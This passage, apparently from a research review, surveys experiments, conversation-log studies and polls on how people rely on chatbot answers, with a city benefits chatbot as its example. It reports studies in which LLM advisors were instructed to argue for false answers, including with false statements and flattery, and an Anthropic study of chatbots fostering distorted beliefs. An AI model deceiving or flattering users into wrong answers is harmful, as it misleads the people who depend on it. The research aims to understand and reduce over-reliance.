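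These figures show that people respond to the wording, but not that they rely on the right answers. Kim and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly with a medical task. Participants used an LLM-based search engine that expressed doubt either in the first person or impersonally, and they could also consult other sources. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that first-person hedging lowers trust in an AI and makes users more accurate. However, *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports that people in the medical experiment who had the AI were still less accurate overall than people who did not. The size of that gap depends on how often the researchers made the AI wrong, but it suggests that hedging reduced the errors caused by the AI without eliminating them.

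Uncertainty wording can help only if a model uses it when its answers are wrong. Suppose the benefits chatbot gives 100 deadlines, 20 of them wrong, and residents check every answer that comes with a warning. If it warns about 15 of the wrong answers and 5 of the right ones, 5 wrong answers remain among the 80 without a warning, or about 6%. If it warns about only 2 of the wrong answers and 5 of the right ones, 18 wrong answers remain among 93, or about 19%, so checking seven answers barely improves on the original error rate of 20%.

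A model that doesn't know a deadline can say so, guess with a warning, or guess without one. Guessing without a warning is the most dangerous because people treat an unmarked answer as fairly confident. The subtitle of *Relying on the Unreliable* refers to language models' "reluctance to express uncertainty", and a city would need to measure how often its own chatbot guesses without a warning before relying on warnings to protect people. The wording of an answer also has to match how likely the model is to be right. Blanchard and colleagues cite work in which explanations that matched the model's internal confidence brought users' confidence closer to the model's accuracy.

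### Explanations and sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) compared explanations and sources, which designers often treat as equivalent forms of transparency. People answered factual questions with help from an LLM whose answers came with or without an explanation and with or without sources. Explanations made people rely more on the LLM whether it was right or wrong. Sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased reliance on right ones.

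Blanchard and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking an answer. A source makes an answer easier to verify, while an explanation can make it feel complete without helping people check it. In the same experiment, people who received explanations rated the responses as better and asked fewer follow-up questions.

Explanations did help in one way, in that people were less likely to rely on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. But designers can't plan for this, since a model that contradicted itself on purpose would be worse. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* acknowledges that sources have a limit too, because junk pages and broken links presumably won't help anyone.

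Irons and colleagues tested how different kinds of support affect people whose only task is to judge whether an AI's answers are true. They showed 162 people in the United States answers extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. The answers gave details such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% were wrong because the researchers had used an LLM to generate plausible mistakes. One wrong answer placed a Scottish study in Canada.

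The researchers divided participants into three groups of 54. One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a standard search algorithm selected as the best matches for the answer. The third read an explanation written by an LLM. Each participant marked 15 answers as correct or incorrect.

| | Full article | Retrieved paragraphs | LLM explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
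| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The calculated rows follow from the published averages if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. In that case, with all shares written as decimals,

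wrong answers accepted = (answers accepted − correct judgements + 0.3) ÷ 0.6

People who read the explanations accepted nearly all the right answers, but they also accepted more than twice as many wrong ones as people who had the article. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.08), so accuracy alone would not have revealed this effect.

In signal detection terms, sensitivity (d′) is about 2.0 for the full article, 1.9 for the paragraphs and 1.8 for the explanations, so the three groups were almost equally good at telling right answers from wrong. Bias (c) is about −0.4, −0.1 and −1.2 respectively. These are rough figures calculated from group averages, but they suggest that the explanations mainly made people readier to say yes.

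Whether that matters depends on how often the AI is wrong and how bad a missed error is. If the acceptance rates stayed the same and fewer than about 18% of answers were wrong, people with explanations would make more correct judgements than people with the article, but they would still miss more of the errors. That would be a bad trade-off for a resident who could lose a month's benefit over a wrong date.

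The experiment is not a fair test of all LLM explanations. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct. In fact, they had instructed that AI to justify the answer it was given, although for some wrong answers it explained the mistake anyway. A model that did check the answers might have produced better results. Irons and colleagues suggest testing explanations that present evidence for and against an answer.

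Participants trusted the explanations no more than others trusted the article or the paragraphs (5.7, 5.7 and 5.5), but unexpectedly, they placed more trust in the AI that had produced the answers. The benefits chatbot could gain trust in the same way by adding a fluent justification to each deadline.

The form of support made no significant difference to accuracy for short facts such as a location, but people with the full article were more accurate on lists and summaries than people with explanations. Three paragraphs may leave out something a summary depends on, and Irons and colleagues recommend sending users to the complete source for such answers. They recruited members of the public, who had little reason to care about the dataset, so professional data curators might check more carefully.

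More detailed sourcing doesn't necessarily lead to more checking. In *PaperTrail* (2026), Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues built an interface that breaks an LLM's answer into separate claims, matches each one to evidence in scientific papers, and marks unsupported claims. They asked 26 researchers to edit LLM-written text with this interface and with ordinary citations. The researchers trusted the LLM significantly less after using the detailed interface, but they changed its text no more than they did with ordinary citations.

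Participants found the interface cluttered and were short of time. The measure of reliance was also crude, since it counted how much text people changed, not whether they corrected errors. Someone who fixed the single false claim in a paragraph would appear to have relied on the LLM almost completely. Even so, the result gives designers reason to doubt that a lower trust rating means more careful use.

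### Disclaimers, highlighting and withheld answers

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), Bo, Wan and Anderson compared three ways of making people think harder about an LLM's advice:

- A **disclaimer** stayed on the screen and encouraged users to verify the answer.
- **Highlighting** marked the words that the model had been least certain about when generating them.
- An **implicit answer** gave the reasoning but left users to work out which answer it supported.

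The researchers randomly assigned 400 people to one of these versions or to ordinary advice. Each person answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas in one jar (403) and jellybeans in another (856). They answered alone, saw advice generated by GPT-4o and answered again, with a bonus for getting it right. The researchers randomly varied the quality of the advice.

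Good advice is harder to define for the jars than for a question with fixed options. If the LLM suggests 300 chickpeas, it is wrong, but its advice still helps someone who guessed 150. Bo and colleagues therefore judged the advice relative to each person's first estimate.

The interventions reduced over-reliance, but generally by reducing all reliance, so people also relied less on useful advice. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the LSAT questions. The implicit answer helped people keep their own correct answers in both tasks, but they took significantly longer. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance and worsened people's impressions of the advice.

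Highlighting may have failed because it marks uncertainty about the next word rather than about whether the claim is true. A model can give "but" and "however" similar probabilities when its conclusion is not in doubt, and it can produce a false number while giving each word a high probability. Users would have to know this to interpret the colours correctly.

The different results for the disclaimer may have a similar explanation, although the experiment did not test it. People who read "verify this" can reread a logic question and look for a flaw in the argument, but they cannot count beans hidden behind other beans. A disclaimer doesn't show which answers are wrong, so it can improve selectivity only when people have some way to check. This one positive result also needs replicating, since it appeared in one of two tasks for one of three interventions, and each person answered only two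 questions per task.

In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after they made the wrong choice about whether to rely on the LLM than after they made the right one. A resident's certainty after talking to a chatbot may therefore be a poor guide to whether she should act.

The wider evidence on general warnings is weak. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed research relevant to what they call organisation-backed advisors, such as a hospital's medical assistant, an airline's service bot or the benefits chatbot. People usually use these systems to get something done rather than to evaluate the software, and they reasonably assume that the system represents the organisation.

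In one experiment, the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students took diagnostic advice. In another, an intervention focused on sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false statements. The sceptical instruction given to Peters and Scharlau's participants also failed to help them. These results suggest that a line such as "AI can make mistakes" does little by itself.

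More specific warnings seem to work better. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study across three kinds of task in which people who read where the AI tended to fail became better at spotting errors and relied on it more appropriately. If city staff found that the benefits chatbot was wrong far more often about shared flats than about other topics, it could show a warning on that topic only.

The review also explains why researchers know so little about how warnings fail. A person might never doubt the answer, might doubt it without checking, or might check and still miss the error. Nearly all the studies measured whether people relied on the AI, but fewer measured doubt or checking, so it is often unclear which of these happened. None compared error-prone subjects with safer ones in the same experiment. Few studied systems that really belonged to an organisation, so the effect of a city's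 logo on scrutiny remains largely unknown.

An organisation cannot count on a disclaimer to protect it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

### Warmth and the decision to check

A link or a warning is useful only if people act on it. Yazan and colleagues studied who checks a chatbot's answers and whether a warm tone discourages checking. The 199 participants answered six factual questions with help from a chatbot that was right on three and wrong on three. They could also search the web or use other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

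Half of the participants used a neutral chatbot. The other half received the same answers rewritten with emojis and emotional language, beginning with "Amazing question!" and ending with an offer to explore the topic further. Both versions linked to sources.

When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that people chose its answer (coefficient 0.72, p = 0.030). The effect was nearly the same size when the chatbot was right (0.66, p = 0.057), although Yazan and colleagues emphasise that it happened specifically with wrong answers. Only the first result meets the usual significance threshold, but that doesn't show that the two effects differ. A simpler reading is that warmth made people somewhat more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. That would also explain why warmth had no significant effect on the number of questions people got right.

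Warmth did not significantly change whether people checked, either. Checking was largely a personal habit, as 82 people visited ordinary websites on all six questions and 63 never did. People who already trusted chatbots were much less likely to check. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether people checked its answer.

Participants also made little use of the chatbot's links, which accounted for only 1% of the ordinary web pages they visited. Most of those who checked preferred to run their own search, but a citation can reassure people who never open it.

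Visiting more websites did not predict accuracy, but the choice of questions may explain this. The researchers chose questions on which sources conflict, and used the most common misleading search result as the chatbot's wrong answer. One question asked which non-primate animals were first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, but a later study of elephants became more famous, so someone who checked "elephants" could easily have found a page that supported that answer.

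People who consulted other AI tools did better on average. The researchers suggest that such tools could be useful for checking answers, but people chose whether to use them, and those who did may have been more careful in other ways. Many people also dropped out rather than install the browser extension, so the sample may not be typical.

### Advice on moral questions

Reasons seem to matter even less when the question is moral. *Justification optional* reports a preregistered experiment in which 1,269 people read advice about a moral dilemma. The researchers varied whether the advice came with an argument and whether participants believed it came from ChatGPT or a human moral advisor.

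Participants did not accept ChatGPT's moral advice more readily when it came with an argument. *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), a preprint of the study, concludes that users need ethical as well as digital literacy to protect them against moral advice from chatbots.

The same was true of advice attributed to a human, so the result does not show that people defer especially to machines. The researchers suggest that any advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma. They are concerned that chatbots make such advice available to everyone at any time.

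The experiment used a written scenario rather than a conversation, and it cannot show over-reliance because a dilemma has no agreed right answer. But the result counts against the idea that a chatbot will prompt moral reflection by giving its reasons. If people had weighed the arguments, the presence of an argument would probably have mattered.

*Humans Follow AI-Advice by (un-)trustworthy Virtual Agents in Ethical Healthcare Decisions* (Dübeler, Schütze and colleagues, 2025) tested a cue that should matter more, the stated source of the AI's training data. Participants played through an illustrated story and received advice on healthcare decisions from Floka, a speaking on-screen character. The researchers made the data sources sound trustworthy, untrustworthy or neutral.

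This information did not significantly change how often people followed the advice or their impressions of Floka. People apparently disregarded a relevant warning, since learning that an advisor was trained on unreliable material is a good reason to be careful. The experiment came from a bachelor's thesis, and a non-significant result cannot rule out a modest effect.

People who found Floka more likeable and intelligent followed its advice more often. The Medical Assistance Systems group's *Poster Presentation at HCI International 2025* describes these perceptions as the only factors that influenced decisions. That claim is too strong for a correlation, since people may also have come to like Floka because its advice matched what they already thought.

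### Advisors that are always wrong

In all these experiments, people had little chance to learn from experience how reliable the advisor was. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments on whether people do learn this. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than a scale model of the Earth. The questions were hard enough that people did no better than chance.

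Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor by text, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The advisor was an LLM instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, using false statements if necessary. On the first four questions, a helpful advisor always argued for the right answer, a mixed one did so twice, and an unhelpful one never did. On the fifth, the advisor always disagreed with the participant's initial answer. The researchers recorded how often participants switched to the advisor's answer.

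| Experiment | Feedback after each answer | Helpful | Mixed | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 123 students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: students in the conversation groups | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: students in the conversation groups | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: adults with an LLM advisor | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: adults with a human advisor | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

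The first two experiments differed only in feedback. Participants who learned the right answer after each conversation followed the unhelpful advisor much less often than the helpful one, but without that feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no difference to how often they followed the advisor. Because the researchers ran these experiments at different times, in the third they randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, and found the same pattern.

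The third experiment, with 420 students, was also a harder test for the advisor. In the first two, the fifth question was one on which participants had little confidence. In the third, it was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, so the advisor always argued for a wrong answer. Without feedback, the always-wrong advisor still talked 48% of people out of a right answer they had been almost sure of. The helpful advisor persuaded 38%, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.351), so it is not evidence that people prefer bad advisors or that they could tell the two apart.

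The people behind the 67% figure gave up a correct answer because an advisor with a perfect record argued against it, though the figure might look like appropriate trust in a helpful advisor. The same feedback that protected people from the bad advisor made them more vulnerable to a good advisor's first mistake, because users couldn't tell from an advisor's overall accuracy whether it was right this time.

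In the first experiment, 80% of participants who disagreed with a helpful advisor switched to its answer in the first conversation, as did 77% of those who disagreed with a mixed one. Over the next three conversations, the switching rate fell to 54% with the mixed advisor and rose to 95% with the helpful one. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in LLMs mostly starts high and falls with evidence of errors. This makes a lack of feedback especially harmful, because people who receive none have no reason to revise their high initial trust.

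Conversation was persuasive in itself. In the third experiment, 42% of students who talked to the LLM switched answers on the last question, compared with 17% of those who saw only a one-line hint naming an answer. But feedback affected both groups in much the same way. Among students who saw only hints and got feedback, 25% followed the hint if its source had been right before, and 6% if it had been wrong. People may therefore have learned whether the advice was a useful signal without forming any deeper relationship with the advisor.

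The fourth experiment compared LLM advisors with human advisors, who were other participants given the same instructions. Across all conversations, people chose the LLM's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65%. In first conversations where the two sides disagreed, the figures were 83% and 50%. A good record significantly increased the LLM's influence on the last question but not the human's. One possible reason is that human advisors often couldn't explain the answers they had to defend. Even when arguing for a true answer, 35% of them made false statements, compared with about 5% of the LLMs.

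Even without feedback, people had some defence against false advice, but it depended on what they already knew. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that when participants were 90% confident, an LLM arguing for the truth had an advantage of about 17 percentage points over one arguing for a falsehood. At 50% confidence, the advantage was about one point. People usually ask a chatbot about things they are unsure of, where this defence is weakest.

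Everyone who talked to an advisor in the student experiments had read that it might not always be correct and that they should think critically. Despite this general warning, most people in the second experiment followed an advisor that had been wrong every time. An LLM that flattered the participant was more likely to succeed, even after the researchers controlled for its other tactics. But the researchers did not randomly assign flattery, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison of warm and neutral chatbots.

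People who received feedback also learned more about the advisor's competence than about its honesty. In the first experiment, participants recognised that the unhelpful advisor had often been wrong, but they rated it about equally likely that it had made mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and that it had followed instructions to mislead them (5.9). Knowing the right answer to a physics question can correct someone's performance trust, but it doesn't show why the advisor was wrong.

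The setting exaggerates some of these effects. Commercial chatbots are not normally instructed to defend a false answer, and most participants were psychology students with little at stake. The LLMs were GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which are no longer the strongest models. Each participant also made only one final decision, after four conversations. These limitations do not explain the difference that feedback made in the third experiment, because the advisors, questions and instructions were the same with and without it.

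### When users never learn the truth

People rarely get feedback outside the laboratory. A resident may discover that a deadline was wrong only weeks later, when she no longer remembers where the date came from, and she may never learn what happened to her question. Jones and colleagues did not study privacy, but if people can't recognise a bad advisor after four wrong answers about physics, they are even less likely to recognise a false notice about a server they can't see.

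A cue shown under these conditions keeps any initial influence. OwnYourAI summarises a certification experiment in which the certificate lost its direct effect once people had used the system, but nothing would similarly correct the impression given by a privacy notice. This strengthens the case for taking the notice's text from the actual storage setting.

Even with immediate feedback, an individual user would learn slowly how reliable a chatbot is if it was usually right. Suppose one chatbot is wrong 5% of the time and another 20% of the time. After five answers, each checked immediately, 77% of the first chatbot's users (0.95⁵) and 33% of the second's (0.8⁵) would have seen no errors, so these users could not tell from errors which chatbot they were using.

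Unlike its residents, the city sees thousands of conversations, and staff could use them to find the topics that need a warning. If a caseworker finds that the chatbot gave a resident a wrong date, staff could also tell her, ideally before the deadline has passed.

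## Evidence from real conversations and public surveys

Experiments can isolate a cue's effect, but they don't show how often chatbots use such cues outside the laboratory, or how people respond when they want an answer for their own purposes. Records of real conversations and public surveys cover far more people. However, researchers don't randomly assign who sees a cue in either case, so it is hard to separate the cue's effect from the effects of whatever else accompanies it.

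### How users reply to a chatbot's answers

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, drawn from about 98,000 English-language conversations in two collections. One, ShareChat, contains conversations that people chose to make public, and the study used those with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. The other, WildChat, contains ChatGPT conversations whose users agreed to let researchers study them.

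An LLM read each pair, along with some of the earlier conversation, and labelled the user's reply:

- **Accepting** means carrying on without visibly questioning the answer.
- **Checking** means asking for evidence or confirmation without offering a different answer.
- **Challenging** means saying that the answer is wrong or proposing another one.

Suppose the benefits chatbot tells a resident that she has 30 days to send her documents. Replying "Where does it say that?" would count as checking, "My letter says 14 days" as challenging, and "Which form do I need?" as accepting. About a quarter of the pairs fitted none of these labels, for example because the chatbot had made no checkable claim. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the remaining 368,644 pairs.

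Biswas and Lin also searched the answers for ethical cues and related features. Appeals to outside authority, such as "research suggests", appeared in 31.9% of the answers, but only 1.33% contained a web address. Such appeals did little to predict whether an answer included a web address (a correlation of 0.03).

The ratio of 24 to 1 is probably too high. A human coder checked about 20 of the answers that the software had flagged as appeals to authority and found that only about two-thirds of them were. Correcting for this reduces the ratio to about 16 to 1. The saved records also omit some of what users saw on screen. Perplexity is a search engine known for showing its sources, yet only 0.5% of its answers in the records contain a written-out web address. Its records store sources in a separate field, which Biswas and Lin could inspect, but the ChatGPT and Gemini records have no such field.

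A chatbot can easily generate a phrase like "research suggests" without giving the reader a source to check. A measure of transparency that counted such phrases would give a chatbot a higher score for sounding well sourced.

### Which cues go with checking

Biswas and Lin calculated how much more common checking and challenging were, relative to accepting, when an answer had a given feature. If 10 users normally check an answer for every 70 who accept it, a ratio of 1.10 means that 11 check it for every 70 who accept it when the feature is present. The calculations adjust for the topic, the length of the answer, its place in the conversation and the chatbot used.

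| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Strong confidence | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| Expression of uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Appeal to outside authority | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Suggestion to check or confirm | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |

Most features were associated with more checking and more challenging. Only uncertainty favoured checking over challenging by a statistically reliable margin, which was just 6%. The margin was 26% in conversations that began with a request for technical help, where users were less likely to challenge an uncertain answer than other answers. Perhaps when an agent admits doubt, users have something to ask about and less to argue with.

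None of these features is a strong predictor of what a given user will do next. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, a model given only the answer's features scored 0.55, and one given the topic, the purpose of the conversation and how far it had progressed scored 0.59.

The calculations for web addresses do not adjust for how sceptical users already were, so they cannot establish that links make people more critical. Scepticism may instead lead to the links, as when a suspicious user asks for a source, gets a link from the chatbot and, still suspicious, keeps asking questions.

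Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. After a challenge, 34.6% of the next replies were also challenges, compared with 10.1% after an accepting reply. When Biswas and Lin shuffled the replies within each conversation, about three-quarters of this gap remained, so most of it arose because some conversations contained more challenges throughout. Cues also occur together, but each calculation tests only one, so the ratio for links also reflects whatever else tends to accompany a link.

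The results also depend on which conversations are studied. In ShareChat, written-out reasoning was associated more with challenging than with checking, while the reverse was true in WildChat. The two collections differ in their users, models and file formats, any of which could explain the discrepancy. People may also publish a conversation because the chatbot said something foolish, which would make challenges look more common than they are.

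### What a transcript leaves out

Neither collection records whether users clicked on a source. A resident who asks about forms gets the label "accepting" whether or not they read the linked rule first. A good link could therefore reduce the checking that appears in a transcript by making it easy to check elsewhere. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, which did record browsing, people who checked answers mostly did so by running their own searches, which a transcript would also have missed. Biswas and Lin would also have missed people who got a bad answer and left, because they could study only answers that received a reply.

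The labels contain errors. In a sample, the human coder agreed with 92% of the "challenging" labels, 89% of the "checking" labels and 81% of the "accepting" labels. If the last figure holds for the whole dataset, about 50,000 of the replies labelled as accepting were mislabelled. Some could be checks or challenges that the model missed, in which case 28.7% is too low. No second coder judged the same replies, so it is unclear whether people would agree on how to distinguish checking from challenging.

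The most serious gap is that nobody recorded whether the answers were right. Accepting a right answer is appropriate reliance, so the 28.7% rate alone cannot show whether users relied on the answers appropriately. If 5% of the answers were wrong, more than four-fifths of the answers that users questioned would have been right, even if users had questioned every wrong one.

A field experiment could fill several of these gaps. The city could show the link to the municipal rule under a random half of its chatbot's answers, count how often residents open it, and have staff check a sample of answers in both groups. Random assignment would spread suspicious residents evenly between the groups. But the experiment would need records that the city promises in its privacy notice to delete, as an audit would.

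### Signs of trust in a public service

*Decoding Trust in Conversational Agent Interactions* (2025), a work-in-progress study from Utrecht University, is closer to the case of the benefits chatbot. It analyses conversations between citizens and a public organisation to find "trust markers", characteristics of an agent that can raise or lower trust. Preliminary findings point to user feedback, switching to a human agent, and the duration and length of the conversation. The aim is to detect when trust is failing so that an employee can step in.

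That would be useful to a city, but each marker can mean more than one thing. A resident might talk to the chatbot for fifteen minutes because she finds it helpful or because it keeps misunderstanding her. She might ask for a human because she has lost confidence in the chatbot or because it has correctly told her that it cannot decide her case. In the second case, her request is a sign that the chatbot explained its limits successfully. Before using these markers to measure trust, researchers would need to ask some of the same users how much they trusted the chatbot and check whether its answers were correct.

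### Developers' studies of their own users

Developers have access to far more conversations than the public collections contain. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers and academic co-authors, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential". This is the risk that a conversation would lead users to a distorted view of reality, value judgements that were not really their own, or actions that conflicted with their values. For example, a chatbot might draft a confrontational message to a relative, which the user sends unchanged and later regrets.

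Anthropic reports that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations showed severe potential for disempowerment, depending on the domain. At those rates, a sample of 1.5 million would contain between 150 and 1,500 such conversations. The data cover one week in December 2025, according to the technology news site The Decoder, so the total over a year would be much larger.

The Decoder also reports that the affected users at first rated these conversations positively. Organisations that judge their chatbots by user ratings could therefore miss this problem, because users who defer too much may be very satisfied.

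The study measures potential effects because a transcript can't confirm what someone later believed or did. It also covers only extreme deference. A resident who follows a wrong deadline from the chatbot has relied on it too much, but her judgement wouldn't count as fundamentally compromised. The low rates are therefore weak evidence of how often people accept ordinary mistakes.

Anthropic was studying its own product, with data that outsiders cannot see. It has since piloted an arrangement that could make such research more independent. According to Anthropic, researchers at Stanford and Oxford each received an analysis of about 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, received an analysis of about 250,000 coding sessions. Anthropic paid for the analyses, and its legal and privacy teams reviewed how the partners had set them up.

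### What pollsters ask

Surveys reach people who never use a chatbot and, unlike most conversation records, can represent a whole population. But "trust in AI" means something different in almost every poll.

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest study, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a collaboration between the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, which helped to fund it. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system by relying on its output or sharing information with it, which is close to how Mayer and colleagues define trust between people.

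Three recent American polls use other questions. Laughlin (2026), in *The AI Trust Report*, presents Morning Consult polling about both AI in general and individual brands. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) includes a question about confidence in companies. YouGov (2026) ran a poll with *The Economist* on trust in AI in general. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) tracks excitement and nervousness, which are related to trust but distinct from it.

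| Poll | Date and population | What people rated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | Nov 2024 to Jan 2025; over 48,000 people in 47 countries | "How willing are you to trust AI [specific application]?" | 46% willing, 19% neither, 35% unwilling |
| Laughlin, general question | 6 May 2026; 1,048 US adults | "In general, how much do you trust AI, if at all?" | 15% a lot, 22% some, 27% a little, 36% not at all |
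| Laughlin, brand tracker | March and April 2026; US adults | Trust in each brand "to do the right thing" (average of ten) | 25% a lot or some, 17% not much or not at all, 58% no opinion |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 Feb 2026; 5,119 US adults | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI "responsibly" | 8% a great deal or quite a bit, 25% some, 59% not too much or none |
| YouGov | 13–16 Feb 2026; US adults | How much they trust AI | 35% a fair amount or more, 58% not much or not at all |
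| Ipsos | 2026; 32 countries | Excitement and nervousness about AI | Nearly equal |

Headlines can overstate the distrust that surveys find. The University of Melbourne's press release *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* states that more than half of people are unwilling to trust AI. In the survey, 35% were unwilling, and the figure passes half only if it includes the 19% who were neither willing nor unwilling. Similarly, the heading "Nearly two-thirds of Americans distrust AI" in Laughlin's report counts people who said they trust AI a little as distrusting it.

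### AI in general, a company or a task

People's stated trust in AI varies with the type or use of AI they are asked about. In the study by Gillespie and colleagues, 52% were willing to trust AI in healthcare, 45% AI in general, 44% generative AI, and 42% AI in human resources. Healthcare was the most trusted use in 42 of the 47 countries.

People's trust in AI in general may be a poor guide to whether they trust it for particular tasks. In Morning Consult's survey of 6 May, 36% said they did not trust AI in general at all. But when the same people chose between statements about how widely to adopt AI, only 21% picked the one saying that it cannot be trusted for most tasks and should be avoided. Another 29% thought it could be trusted for select tasks.

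Morning Consult calculates net trust by subtracting the share of people who distrust something from the share who trust it. Net trust was −14 when people judged whether AI companies would use AI responsibly, but it averaged about +8 across ten individual AI brands when people judged whether each would do the right thing. Most people had no opinion of the typical brand, and the brand tracker let them say so, whereas the published answers to the general question include no such option. A general question may therefore collect many opinions that people form on the spot.

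The benefits chatbot carries the name of a city rather than an AI brand. In the same American survey, state and local government scored −22 for using AI responsibly, below AI companies, while healthcare providers scored −1 and respondents gave themselves +16. An official logo may therefore reassure some residents and worry others. The effect of a federal agency's logo could also change over time, even if the chatbot stays the same. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) reports that between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans with a high level of trust in federal agencies rose from 26% to 49%, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%.

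Some polls also measure views of AI's performance and morality separately. Gillespie and colleagues found that 65% of people thought AI systems had the technical ability to give accurate output and a helpful service, but only 52% thought they were safe and ethical to use. Pew Research Center found that 54% of Americans who don't use chatbots cited concern about their personal information as a major reason, and 45% cited doubts about accuracy. Only 13% of the Americans in Laughlin's report agreed that AI companies are upfront about the limits and risks of their products.

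Ethical cues address these doubts, but none of these polls showed respondents a cue, so we can't use them to predict whether one would change anyone's mind.

### Why use can rise while trust falls

Gillespie and colleagues compared 17 countries in 2022 and 2024. The share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52% to 43%, the share who considered them trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%, and the share who felt worried rose from 49% to 62%. In the United States, Laughlin reports that the share who don't trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026. Chatbot use rose from 31% to 49% over two years.

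Pew Research Center found that confidence in companies did not fall between August 2024 and February 2026. In both surveys, 59% expressed little or no confidence, even though chatbot use rose from 33% to 49%. Pew had changed its question about use from whether people had ever used a chatbot to whether they "ever use" one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would probably say yes to the first and no to the second, so the new wording is unlikely to explain the increase.

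Average trust in AI brands also rose with use until October 2025. It then fell, but in April 2026 it was still higher than in January 2025. In Japan, willingness to rely on AI fell from 43% in 2022 to 21% in 2024, but Morning Consult found that use of ChatGPT and trust in it both rose there in the year to April 2026. Comparisons that begin in 2022 may mostly reflect a single sudden shift in attitudes, which Ipsos found between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, after ChatGPT appeared. Ipsos has found little change since.

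Use and trust sometimes diverge, partly because people can use a tool without trusting it much. In a report on chatbots and health, Pew Research Center (2026) cites its earlier finding that people who get health information from chatbots or social media are more likely to call it convenient than accurate. Some use is barely a choice, such as reading the AI summaries that search engines put above their results, which 60% of Americans do. Half of the employees surveyed by Gillespie and colleagues felt they would be left behind if they didn't use AI.

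People may also be thinking of different things. A resident can find a chatbot useful for deadlines and still say that she distrusts "AI" because she has read about layoffs or fake videos. Laughlin suggests that news of this kind contributed to the fall in brand trust after October 2025. Gillespie and colleagues suggest instead that people who use AI more become more aware of its limitations. This would fit the laboratory finding by Jones and colleagues that trust in LLMs starts high and falls as users see errors. But people who never use AI can't have learned about its errors through use, and the two explanations haven't been tested against each other.

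New users can even make trust in AI appear to fall when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose that 30 people use chatbots and 70 don't, and that 20 people in each group trust AI. If 20 of the non-users start using chatbots, and 10 of them trust AI, the share who trust AI falls from 67% to 60% among users and from 29% to 20% among non-users.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Users who trust AI | 20 of 30 (67%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
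| Non-users who trust AI | 20 of 70 (29%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Everyone who trusts AI | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

Trust falls among users because the newcomers trust AI less than the early users did, and it falls among non-users because the most trusting of them have left the group. A company that surveys only its own customers could mistake this for disappointment with its product. But movement between the groups can't explain the falls that Laughlin and Gillespie and colleagues report, which are for whole populations, so some people must have changed their answers, though not necessarily their minds.

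### Why a poll can't show whether trust is appropriate

A fall in trust is bad for companies that sell AI, but it may be good or bad for users. Suppose people expect 70% of a chatbot's answers to be right when only 60% are. Two years later, they expect 65%, but the chatbot has improved and 85% are right. Trust has gone from 10 points too high to 20 points too low. If the chatbot had not improved, the same fall would have left trust only 5 points too high. A poll measures only what people expect, so it can't distinguish these cases.

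The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asks how much of the time people think they can trust "the information generated by AI", from almost all of the time to hardly ever. This question is more promising because the answers at least resemble an error rate, but it covers every system and subject at once. "Most of the time" might be accurate for someone who asks a current model about recipes but far too generous for someone who asks an outdated one about benefits for shared flats.

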